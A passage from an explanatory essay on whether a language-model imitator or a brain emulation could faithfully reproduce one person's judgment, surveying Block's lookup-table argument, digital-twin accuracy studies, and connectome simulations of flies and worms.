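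The essay's remedy is to feed the network recordings from the person's brain as well, which makes her next action much easier to predict. For a system whose actions are fully determined, predicting takes no more work than simulating. This approach might succeed, but it gives up the imitator's main attraction, which was that nobody had to record a brain.

### Block's lookup table

Dennett's principle concerns the simplest way to fake something. If simplicity doesn't matter, a machine with no intelligence can fake an hour's conversation, as Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

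Block imagines a simple machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies in a list. A huge team has written the list, which contains every conversation two people could type in an hour in which the second party's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. After each remark, the machine finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far and types out the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

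Block thinks Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent. His argument requires only that some ways of producing the behavior don't count as intelligence. He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Supporters of emulation should be careful about borrowing this argument, because Block also doubts the intelligence of a machine that imitates you by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body.

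Philosophers have attacked the argument in different ways. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami replied that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), McDermott asked where the table would come from. If cognitive scientists had a working computer model of a mind, they could automatically convert it into a table by working out all its replies in advance. The table might then be the same mind, running faster but with a shorter life.

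McDermott's question about the table's origin matters more for trusting a copy than the question of whether the table thinks. If someone derived the table from a faithful model of the safety researcher, it would refuse whenever she would. If a team filled it with guesses about her, colleagues who trusted the copy would be relying on the team's judgment of when she would refuse.

In any case, nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred:

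(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version, which stores only one reply to each remark. The other party's fifty remarks can still vary freely, so this version needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

McDermott's count is more careful. He limits the questioner to 500 characters a turn and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, which leaves roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and the Planck length is far smaller than any particle. Even with one entry per cubic Planck length, the universe could not hold a table covering the first turn. Over fifty turns, the number of entries exceeds 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰.

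Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a good answer to behaviorists, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an imitator that engineers could build.

### What limited size forces an imitator to do

A network with a trillion adjustable 16-bit numbers holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store a separate answer to every remark that might open a conversation. If such a network replies well to new remarks, it must compute the replies from something far more compact than a table of answers. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hajek wanted the Turing test to also require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it would have to compress what it knows about the world.

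This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that real imitators are just Block's table. Block considered a similar amendment, under which a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids an explosive search. He said that anyone who adopts it concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He was right, but a defender of imitators can accept that.

A more serious problem is that the requirement is weak. Limited size forces the network to learn some general rule but doesn't determine which one. Suppose the safety researcher and a typical careful reviewer would agree on 95 of every 100 releases. A network that has learned only how typical reviewers decide will predict her decisions correctly 95 percent of the time, though it contains nothing specific to her. Learning the other five cases takes more data and capacity and improves the score only slightly. The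 network may learn them properly, or it may learn only a crude correction, such as that she is stricter than average or that people of her age and education tend to be. Even a rule that fits all hundred cases may give different answers from hers in new conditions.

### How well language models copy individuals

Researchers have begun to measure this with digital twins, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. They usually make one by putting the person's earlier answers, or a long interview with her, into the model's prompt.

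Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported an early large test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and a language model then answered survey questions on their behalf. People don't answer such questions exactly the same way twice, so the team asked participants to repeat the survey two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model predicted participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

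Toubia and colleagues then released *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins were 71.7 percent accurate, which is about 88 percent of the participants' own consistency. It also reports that the twins reproduced about half of the behavioral effects the original study tested.

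Figures like 85 and 88 percent mean little unless we know how well a model would do if it knew nothing about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone is to share an article or apply for a job, and asked the twins the same questions. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when its human answered 5 gets 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

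| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model about 500 of a person's answers instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It did improve the correlation with the person's actual answers, but only to about that between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated, and they varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the underlying model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. One would expect these results from a network that has learned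 how people in general answer and makes a small correction for each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, warning that a low average error is not by itself evidence that a model has captured an individual.

The twins were not especially good at predicting group averages either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

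Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and rerun the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, with better results. On 150 General Social Survey questions, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, and a model given only demographics was right 60.4 percent of the time. Given both the interview and the person's other survey answers, the model was right 72.8 percent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

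The twins covered about two thirds of the distance between 59.3, the score for always giving the most common answer, and 79.5. This is a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which gives 92 percent, because by that method the most common answer gets 75 percent even though it is the same for everyone. In a check on 200 participants, the twins' answers also matched their own person's more often (73 percent) than they matched those of a model given no information about any individual (64 percent). So these twins contain real information about individuals, at least about their attitudes.

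It's hard to say how much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result is due to the newer model, because the questions differed too. Responses to an attitude survey may be easier to predict from a person's other attitudes than responses to a new experiment are. Some of the successes also come from sensible inferences about a person's circumstances and have little to do with judgment. Park and colleagues note, for example, that a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

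### Results on values

The part of Park and colleagues' study most relevant to values is a set of economic games played for real money. In one, the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Others test whether people trust a partner, repay trust, or contribute to a common fund. Each choice was scored from 0 to 1, and guessing the sample average for everyone gave an average error of 0.28. Twins given only demographics had an error of 0.27, and twins given the interview and survey had one of 0.29. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A model fine-tuned on other participants' choices had an error of 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

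The model learned a good deal about what people think from a two-hour interview and a long survey, but nothing useful about how they would divide money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when money or reputation is at stake. If so, this gap is serious for an imitator of the safety researcher, because her reports and emails are full of expressed values, while her colleagues want to know what she does when signing would be easier.

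Language models can look much better than this on moral questions when their answers are compared with average human ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, from yelling at a server to harming someone, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages. Most people agree that harming someone is worse than yelling at a server, and a model can learn that without learning how any one person differs from the rest.

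Peng and colleagues found that their twins tracked individuals somewhat better than usual on questions about conflict and helping others. The twins did worse where one answer was clearly more respectable than another, and they seemed to lean toward the respectable one. A copy with that bias would look more honest on a questionnaire than the person it copies, which is a problem if people want to trust the copy.

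### Rare, high-stakes and novel decisions

None of these studies tests a decision like the one about the Thursday log. They cover attitudes, ratings, intentions and choices involving modest sums, and nobody's job or safety depends on the answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has a more serious subject. It gives a model 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney and has it predict 20 more. But all 40 cases are of the same kind, with the patients' characteristics varied at random, so the task doesn't test whether the model can predict decisions unlike those it was given.

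The little evidence on novelty is discouraging. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and Peng and colleagues tested whether twins do the same. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result was in the model's training data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gives the sensible rule that a conclusion is invalid if it depends on an ability the twin lacks, however accurate the twin is on other things.

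Average accuracy can't make up for this, because it counts every question equally. If one release in two hundred were like the one on Thursday, a copy that signed every such release and matched the researcher on all the others would score 99.5 percent.

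## The view that neurons and synapses must be copied

Supporters of whole brain emulation mostly propose to copy a person's neurons, the connections between them and the strengths of those connections. An imitator trained on the safety researcher's reports has only three or four examples from which to predict her rare refusals. An emulation would contain whatever made her refuse, so it would refuse too, even if nobody had ever seen her do so.

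The makers of an emulation wouldn't need to know how she thinks, either. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that they need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes. If the parts and rules are right, her way of weighing a missing test run should emerge from them as it does in her head. But if the database leaves out a part that matters, the makers may not notice, because they have no separate account of her thinking to check the emulation against.

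### Scale separation

A usable list of parts has to stop at some level of detail, and it can stop only where there is scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom explain scale separation by contrasting a laser with a turbulent fluid.

Inside a laser, a vast number of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. The light forms large-scale patterns that physicists call modes, and a simulation can accurately follow how the modes grow and decay without representing a single atom. Turbulence has no such gap between scales. Small swirls alter larger ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the whole of the small scale. (This is a little strong. Engineers estimate the average drag on a wing without tracking every swirl, though they can't say where a given swirl will go.)

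Sandberg and Bostrom consider four possible cut-offs in the brain, levels below which the details don't matter to what happens above.

| Possible cut-off | What a model could leave out | Sandberg and Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Minicolumns, small groups of cortical neurons | The activity of individual neurons | Perhaps less likely |
| Synapses | The chemistry inside a synapse, except for its effect on signals and synaptic strength | Possible |
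| Concentrations of molecules | The movements of single molecules | Possible |
| Atoms | Everything smaller than an atom | Likely, but very demanding to compute |

They also cite evidence that a disturbance as small as electrically stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This counts against a cut-off at minicolumns, at least in some circumstances, but not against one at synapses, because a model at that level still represents every neuron.

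In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a usable cut-off, but they don't claim to have shown it. They acknowledge that if someone showed there was none, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Every model would then omit details that affect what it keeps, just as describing the four-state counter as "odd" or "even" omits what decides its next state. Scientists could still simulate particular phenomena in the brain, but not reproduce its causal dynamics as a whole.

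In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need detail at levels 4 to 6, which run from spiking neurons and synapses down to the concentrations of metabolites and transmitters. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought some elements at levels 8 and 9, the form and location of protein complexes, might be necessary at least initially, although mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The first builders may need the extra detail because they won't yet know what they can safely omit.

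The roadmap's acknowledgments name only thirteen participants, so four dissenters is a sizable share. The consensus also covers a wide range. Chemical modulation first appears at level 5, so only a copy of the researcher at level 5 or finer would represent dopamine separately. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought that capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least level 4. Capturing everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and changes in protein levels contribute would, he thought, probably take level 6 or finer. Other participants put the minimum for individual properties at level 5.

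### The argument from speed

One argument for a cut-off near the synapse starts from how fast people think. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, set it out in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the discussion of his uploading plan. He called it the standard argument for ignoring most of the material in the brain:

1. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly.
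2. In so short a time, a chemical can't diffuse much farther than the tiny gap at a synapse.
3. So any fast signal that isn't crossing a synapse must be electrical.
4. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, and in brain tissue these exist only across membranes.
5. So all the information processing in thought depends on what happens at membranes and synapses.

The second step relies on the fact that the time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. For a small molecule in water, the time in milliseconds is very roughly the square of the distance in micrometers. Such a molecule crosses a synaptic gap of 0.02 micrometers in under a microsecond. It takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10 micrometers, roughly the width of a cell body, and about a quarter of an hour to travel a millimeter. If the argument works, an emulation can ignore the chemical tags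 on DNA, the networks of genes that regulate one another, and the microtubules that give cells their internal skeleton.

Davidad thinks a copy needs more than the shapes of the neurons and a map of their connections, and that people often overlook differences in the membrane. Proteins embedded in the membrane turn incoming transmitters into electrical signals, shape those signals and release transmitter at the far end of the neuron. He expects there are at least dozens of importantly different kinds, which respond to different ions or act at different speeds. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could therefore behave differently, so he wants to measure how densely each kind of protein is packed at each place.

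The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has a more optimistic hypothesis, that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and that a cell's shape reveals its type. Davidad doubts this because he thinks much of what a person remembers is stored in the relative densities of receptors at her synapses, which would differ between two cells of the same type. He allows that a synapse's size might be a good enough guide to its strength, which would make scanning much easier.

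Davidad put the chance that membrane proteins will be an obstacle to uploading at about 70 percent, mainly because it is hard to label enough kinds of protein for a microscope to tell apart. He put the chance for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at about 30 percent, after another participant objected that glia influence how synapses transmit signals, how they change, and how fast neurons conduct. He agreed that a working human mind might require some knowledge of what glia do, but said that whatever glia compute probably also depends on their membrane proteins, which the scan would include anyway. Both figures are rough guesses about what could hold up an engineering project, not estimates of the probability that glia or membrane proteins carry a person's values.

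The third step is also less certain than it seems. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings from the roundworm *C. elegans* suggest that many rapid effects of one neuron on another depend on signals released outside synapses.

### Judgment takes longer than a reaction

A bigger problem for the speed argument is that it is about reaction time. It fits a driver who brakes for a child much better than a reviewer who reads a log, feels uneasy, goes for a walk and rejects the release an hour later. In that hour, slow chemical processes have plenty of time to affect her decision. Her judgment also took years to form, as she approved releases, saw some go wrong and changed what she looked for.

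Davidad's argument has a good reply to part of this, which is that slow processes can leave their results in the fast machinery. If ten years of reviewing changed the researcher's synapses, a copy of her current synapses contains what she learned, and its makers don't have to simulate the ten years. For the first few seconds, an emulation built this way might react to the Thursday log just as she would.

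After that, it also needs the rules by which synapses change. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, if the state x includes the strength of each synapse, the rule f must include how those strengths change with experience. In a living brain, lasting changes in strength depend on gene activity and the making of new proteins, both of which the speed argument was supposed to let the makers ignore. Like the researcher rebuilt from chips that never change, a copy with fixed synapses would keep her old lessons but form no lasting new ones. For example, it would not read that team's reports more carefully for months after Thursday, as she would.

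An emulation may still be able to use a short rule for when a synapse strengthens and by how much, instead of simulating every gene. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest stopping at this level of detail for synapses. Evidence for such a rule has to come from studies of how synapses change, not from the speed of thought.

### What neuroscientists believe about memory

The closest survey of expert opinion on this view is about memory. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About one in thirteen people who received the invitation responded, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

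Of the participants, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. There is good evidence that memory doesn't depend on uninterrupted brain activity, since long-term memories can survive surgery in which doctors silence the brain by cooling the patient and stopping the circulation. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, note that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive proof is still missing. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that the dendritic spines on mature neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the tissue warms. This complicates the case for synapses, because something other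 than the spines must preserve their locations.

The survey's participants agreed less about how finely one would have to measure a preserved brain to read out a memory. Most thought the measurement could ignore the atomic details of molecules but would have to capture structures about 500 nanometers across. They had no clear consensus about the scales in between, although a majority thought one would need to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

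This need not conflict with the 70.5 percent, because the two questions are different. Memory could consist of synaptic strengths even if the strength of a synapse in dead tissue can't be learned without counting its receptors. That is close to davidad's reason for wanting to measure proteins. The emulation might then run at level 4 or 5 even though its makers had to scan at the level of molecules.

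The survey then asked participants to imagine a perfectly preserved brain, a complete map of its structure, and recordings of brain activity from other members of the same species. They gave a median estimate of 40 percent that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory behavior. The median rose to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded from that individual's own brain cells before death. The typical participant therefore thought that structure and general knowledge of the species might well leave out something about the individual.

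On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median estimate was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Expertise in memory made no significant difference. The median participant gave even odds that the first emulation of a worm would exist by about 2045, of a mouse by 2065 and of a human by 2125.

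None of these questions was about values. The survey's examples of a memory were the route through a maze and a password. The researcher could remember every case she has reviewed and come to care less about the people in them, so a copy that passed every memory test could still sign. Her values may well be stored in her synapses too, but that doesn't follow from the 70.5 percent majority's claim about memory.

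### A fly's brain as a wiring diagram

Scientists can test how much wiring explains by simulating a complete connectome with as little else added as possible. The adult fruit fly is the best subject so far because several complete maps of its brain exist and experimenters know what many of its neurons do.

The model that most later work builds on is one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It treats every neuron in the fly's brain as the same simple device:

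τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. The constants τₘ (20 milliseconds) and τₛ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. If another neuron connects to it through n synapses, each spike from that neuron raises g by n × 0.275 millivolts if the connection is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the connection is inhibitory. Under these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so most connections affect firing only in combination with others.

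All the differences between neurons in this model come from the map. The 0.275 was its one free parameter, and Shiu's team set it so that a taste of sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions, which is impressive for a model with no ion channels, neuromodulators or learning. But as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out, feeding is an instinct, so the result is not evidence about what an individual fly remembers.

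### The fly models of 2026

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equations and parameter values to a larger map, which includes the nerve cord that controls the fly's legs and wings. Their network has 172,433 neurons. They picked 15 pathways with known roles in behavior and wrote down in advance what would count as success. They also ran each test on a network that kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled its partners, to check whether the results depended on the actual wiring.

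Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar activated the feeding neuron, bitterness suppressed it, and the neurons that detect a looming object activated the giant fiber, a large neuron that triggers escape. Four more passed only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2 percent of their target's input synapses.

Minnick and colleagues traced several of the partial successes to something the map leaves out. The giant fiber should activate the neuron that makes the fly jump, but the map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them. In a real fly, gap junctions also join the two cells, but the map doesn't record these direct electrical connections. When the researchers added a connection by hand to represent them, the pathway worked. The neurons that steer a walking fly work partly by reducing activity on one side, so the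 model produced the right kind of effect only when it had some background activity to reduce.

The model's sense of smell went wrong in a more basic way. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about odors, respond to a given odor. In the model, 68 percent did, and once they had started they kept firing without any odor. Weakening one class of connections to 15 percent of the strength implied by the map brought the figure into the normal range. In the fly, the cells that make these connections seem to excite other cells largely through electrical connections, but the model had counted their chemical synapses at full strength. The number of synapses is evidently not always a good measure of a connection's effect.

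This error also changed what the model learned. The map contains no rule for learning, so Minnick and colleagues added one that weakens certain outputs of the Kenyon cells when punishment arrives. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to an odor, and afterward none did. But the uncorrected network learned the same avoidance when punishment came without an odor, because its Kenyon cells were firing even then. When the one class of connections that had been too strong was weakened, the same learning rule produced avoidance only if punishment was paired with the odor. A copy of the researcher with a comparable error might treat her on Thursday's evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from what followed.

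### What the wiring contributed

Minnick and colleagues also put their network in a simulated body and let it look for food by smell. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odor sources, while one with shuffled wiring reached 18 percent. This looks like strong evidence that the wiring produced the navigation.

Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the setup in *The cyborg fly*. His version reached an average of 22.8 of 32 sources, fewer than the original, but shuffling the wiring still made it much worse. In both versions, a rule the researchers had written turned the fly toward or away from the stronger smell. The network supplied the rule with one number, the valence, which set whether the fly approached or avoided the odor and how strongly. When Muñoz Arias fixed this number at +1, the shuffled network reached 22.9 sources and the intact one 23.5. When he switched the rule off, the intact network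 did no better than a random walk.

Minnick and colleagues had been open about the rule, and had themselves restored approach behavior in damaged networks by fixing the valence. The valence is the closest these models come to anything like a value, though a crude one, since it determines whether the fly treats a smell as good or bad. In the uncorrected network, the neurons that set it fired almost the same total number of spikes for each of eight odors, so there is little sign that the wiring produced a preference for one smell over another.

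Muñoz Arias also ran complete maps of a female and a male fly in existing models of the fly's body, to which he added simulated muscles and motors. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar on the mouthparts and resisted when he pushed a leg joint. Without an engineered controller, neither could stand, walk on six legs or fly stably, and the flying model tipped over within a quarter of a second. He suggests several reasons: synapse counts are only a proxy for synaptic strength, the models lack neuromodulation, learning and most gap junctions, and the simulated body may not move like a real one.

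His shuffling experiments tested how exact the wiring has to be. When he swapped neurons' partners for others of the same type, the feeding neuron still responded. When he kept every partner but shuffled the numbers of synapses, it almost stopped responding. The leg reflex needed more exact wiring, since in most tests its strength changed even when he swapped partners within a type. So the level of detail a copy needs differs between functions of the same nervous system. Someone who showed that a coarse copy preserved the researcher's reflexes, or her grammar, would still have to test whether it preserved her judgment.

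More detail didn't always help, either, since added detail makes a model more faithful only if it is correct. When Muñoz Arias modeled the leg circuits with individual spikes, they almost never produced a stepping rhythm. They did when he used a coarser model that represents each neuron by its average firing rate and gave it a smooth command.

Training can hide errors of this kind. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into the architecture of a whole-body controller, and Minnick and colleagues describe a controller of this sort that learns to move the body through trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning). They also describe how other researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. Walking well is therefore weak evidence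 that a connectome is right unless the researchers also show that a wrong one would do worse.

### Worms, mice and individuals

The worm should be easier to model than the fly, since it has only about 300 neurons and scientists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Yet the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025 reproduce only a few behaviors. The most integrated, BAAIWorm, represents 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel and makes a simulated worm zigzag toward an attractive chemical. Its makers adjusted the properties of its synapses until the network's activity matched recordings, rather than reading them off the map. Other researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and used them to predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead.

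Much less data is available for mammals. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain in that review covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call attempts to model whole mouse and human brains proofs of concept. Some test whether a computer can handle so many neurons. Others fill in most of the wiring from statistical rules, and a model with statistically typical wiring can't contain what an individual mouse has learned.

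Even the fly models have not been tested as copies of individuals. Their makers compared them with how flies generally behave, not with the particular fly whose brain supplied the map. Muñoz Arias's male and female models did behave differently. For instance, only the male model prepared to take off when a dark disc loomed. But he warns that with one animal of each sex, nobody can tell whether such a difference reflects sex, individual variation or mistakes in the maps.

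A participant in the discussion of davidad's plan suggested testing more directly by teaching a worm where to forage, uploading it, and seeing whether the upload remembers. This would be the first step from copying a species to copying an individual. The test might not go much further than memory, though. Zanichelli and colleagues note that worms show so little individuality that they are hard to use for studying how individuals come to differ.

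## The view that chemistry, metabolism and the body must be included

The simulated flies couldn't stand on their own, possibly because their makers left out most of the chemistry. Several philosophers and neuroscientists think leaving it out would be a serious problem for any copy of a mind, and some think a copy also needs a metabolism or a body. Some expect a copy without the chemistry to behave differently from the original, while others think it could behave the same way and still feel nothing. The safety researcher's colleagues need to know which of these concerns applies to them.

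### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a copy of a person's connectome would have her psychology. A connectome doesn't record serotonin, dopamine or hormones, and these change what the neurons do. A neuromodulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or switch a whole circuit on or off. Mandelbaum notes that even supporters of connectome research accept that drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. So one wiring diagram is compatible with very different psychological states, and a copy made from the diagram alone might be sickly and sluggish when the original is full of energy.

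The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of brain emulations, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that none of this is new. He says that every discussion of emulation he has seen in more than thirty years considered how much detail inside the neuron a copy would need, and that most people expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient. His description fits Sandberg and Bostrom, whose level 5 includes chemical modulation. But the consensus at their workshop started at level 4, which leaves out chemical modulation, so Mandelbaum's objection applies to the most optimistic part of that consensus.

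The roundworm *C. elegans* provides the most direct test of how much the wiring explains. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head while recording calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. They measured whether activity in one neuron affected another, how strongly and how fast, for 23,433 pairs. The results differed from the predictions of a model based on the worm's anatomy. Randi's team then repeated the measurements in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can act on neurons some distance from where they are released. Some of the effects depended on this release. Many of these were between neurons with no direct connection, and some took less than a second.

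Those fast effects count against davidad's argument from speed, though they may weaken it less in people. A worm's head is only tens of micrometers across, so a molecule can diffuse quickly from one neuron to many others. Diffusion is far too slow to do this across the centimeters that separate regions of a human brain.

Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, also in 2023, drafted a map of where neuropeptide signaling could occur among the worm's 302 neurons. They combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons carry a receptor for it, and which receptors each peptide activates in biochemical tests. The resulting network is much denser than the network of synapses, and scientists have rarely studied some of its most connected neurons. The map shows possible signals, whereas Randi's team measured actual ones. Together, the two studies show that even a complete list of a worm's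 synapses would leave out some of the influences between its neurons.

### What a neuron has to do

Cao doubts that a neuron's chemistry comes in separate parts that engineers could add one at a time. If it doesn't, adding neuropeptides to the list might not be enough. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, she argues that evolution has tangled the brain's signaling with its upkeep. For example, ATP, which supplies energy inside cells, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, glial cells that help regulate synapses, directly control some behavior in fruit flies, including startle responses.

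The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes up her argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signaling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. It can reach a neuron from any side, so a chip that replaced the neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth adds a study suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes to prevent a buildup of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip would have no such damage to prevent, but it would still have to reproduce those spikes because other neurons receive them.

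Cao compares silicon brains with green ones. A brain's color has nothing to do with its function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate, and they might rule out a silicon one for the same reason. She explicitly limits her argument to whether anything else could have the brain's functional organization, and leaves open whether such a thing would be conscious.

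According to Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that replacing neurons with nonliving parts will inevitably change how the system works inside and how it behaves. If he is right, Chalmers's thought experiment rests on a false premise, because it assumes that behavior stays the same.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith explains why the parts of living things are unusual. The chemistry that keeps a cell alive takes place in water at a scale of nanometers, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by biasing this random motion in useful directions, rather than by parts pushing each other like gears. He thinks even the earliest metabolisms were probably complex, because real chemicals have many side reactions. He also thinks it would be very hard for life to arise at any other scale.

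Godfrey-Smith also thinks cognition grew out of this activity. Bacteria sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive, for instance by adjusting which genes they use. He calls this "proto-cognitive" and distinguishes it from a set of logical operations that serves no metabolic purpose. He wants to explain both thought and experience this way. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that he succeeds at neither, largely because of the nature of metabolism and the way it divides into modules.

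Even if Godfrey-Smith is right about where minds came from, a later mind might not need everything its ancestors needed. And even if replacing a neuron inevitably changed a person's behavior, the change could be small. A researcher with one artificial neuron might answer emails a few milliseconds later but still refuse to sign any release she would have refused before. The arguments about what neurons do are a good reason to doubt that a simple chip could replace one, but they don't show which details her decisions depend on.

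### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think it is a mistake to separate the brain's program from its material. They set out their alternative, biological computationalism, in a December 2025 paper, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, and Milinkovic explains it in a talk with the same title. They agree that brains compute, but think they do so differently from digital computers in three respects.

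Brains mix discrete events with continuous change. A spike either happens or doesn't, but it depends on voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly. Some neurons never spike and instead add up incoming spikes into a graded voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Neurons also affect one another slightly through the electric fields they produce together.

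Brains also have no clean division between scales. A programmer can ignore the transistors because engineers designed the computer so that the program's steps don't depend on them. Milinkovic and Aru argue that nobody designed a brain this way, and that ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity all shape one another. Seth describes an experiment that illustrates the point, in which Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting configurations depended on where components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room, so a circuit diagram would not have explained why they worked.

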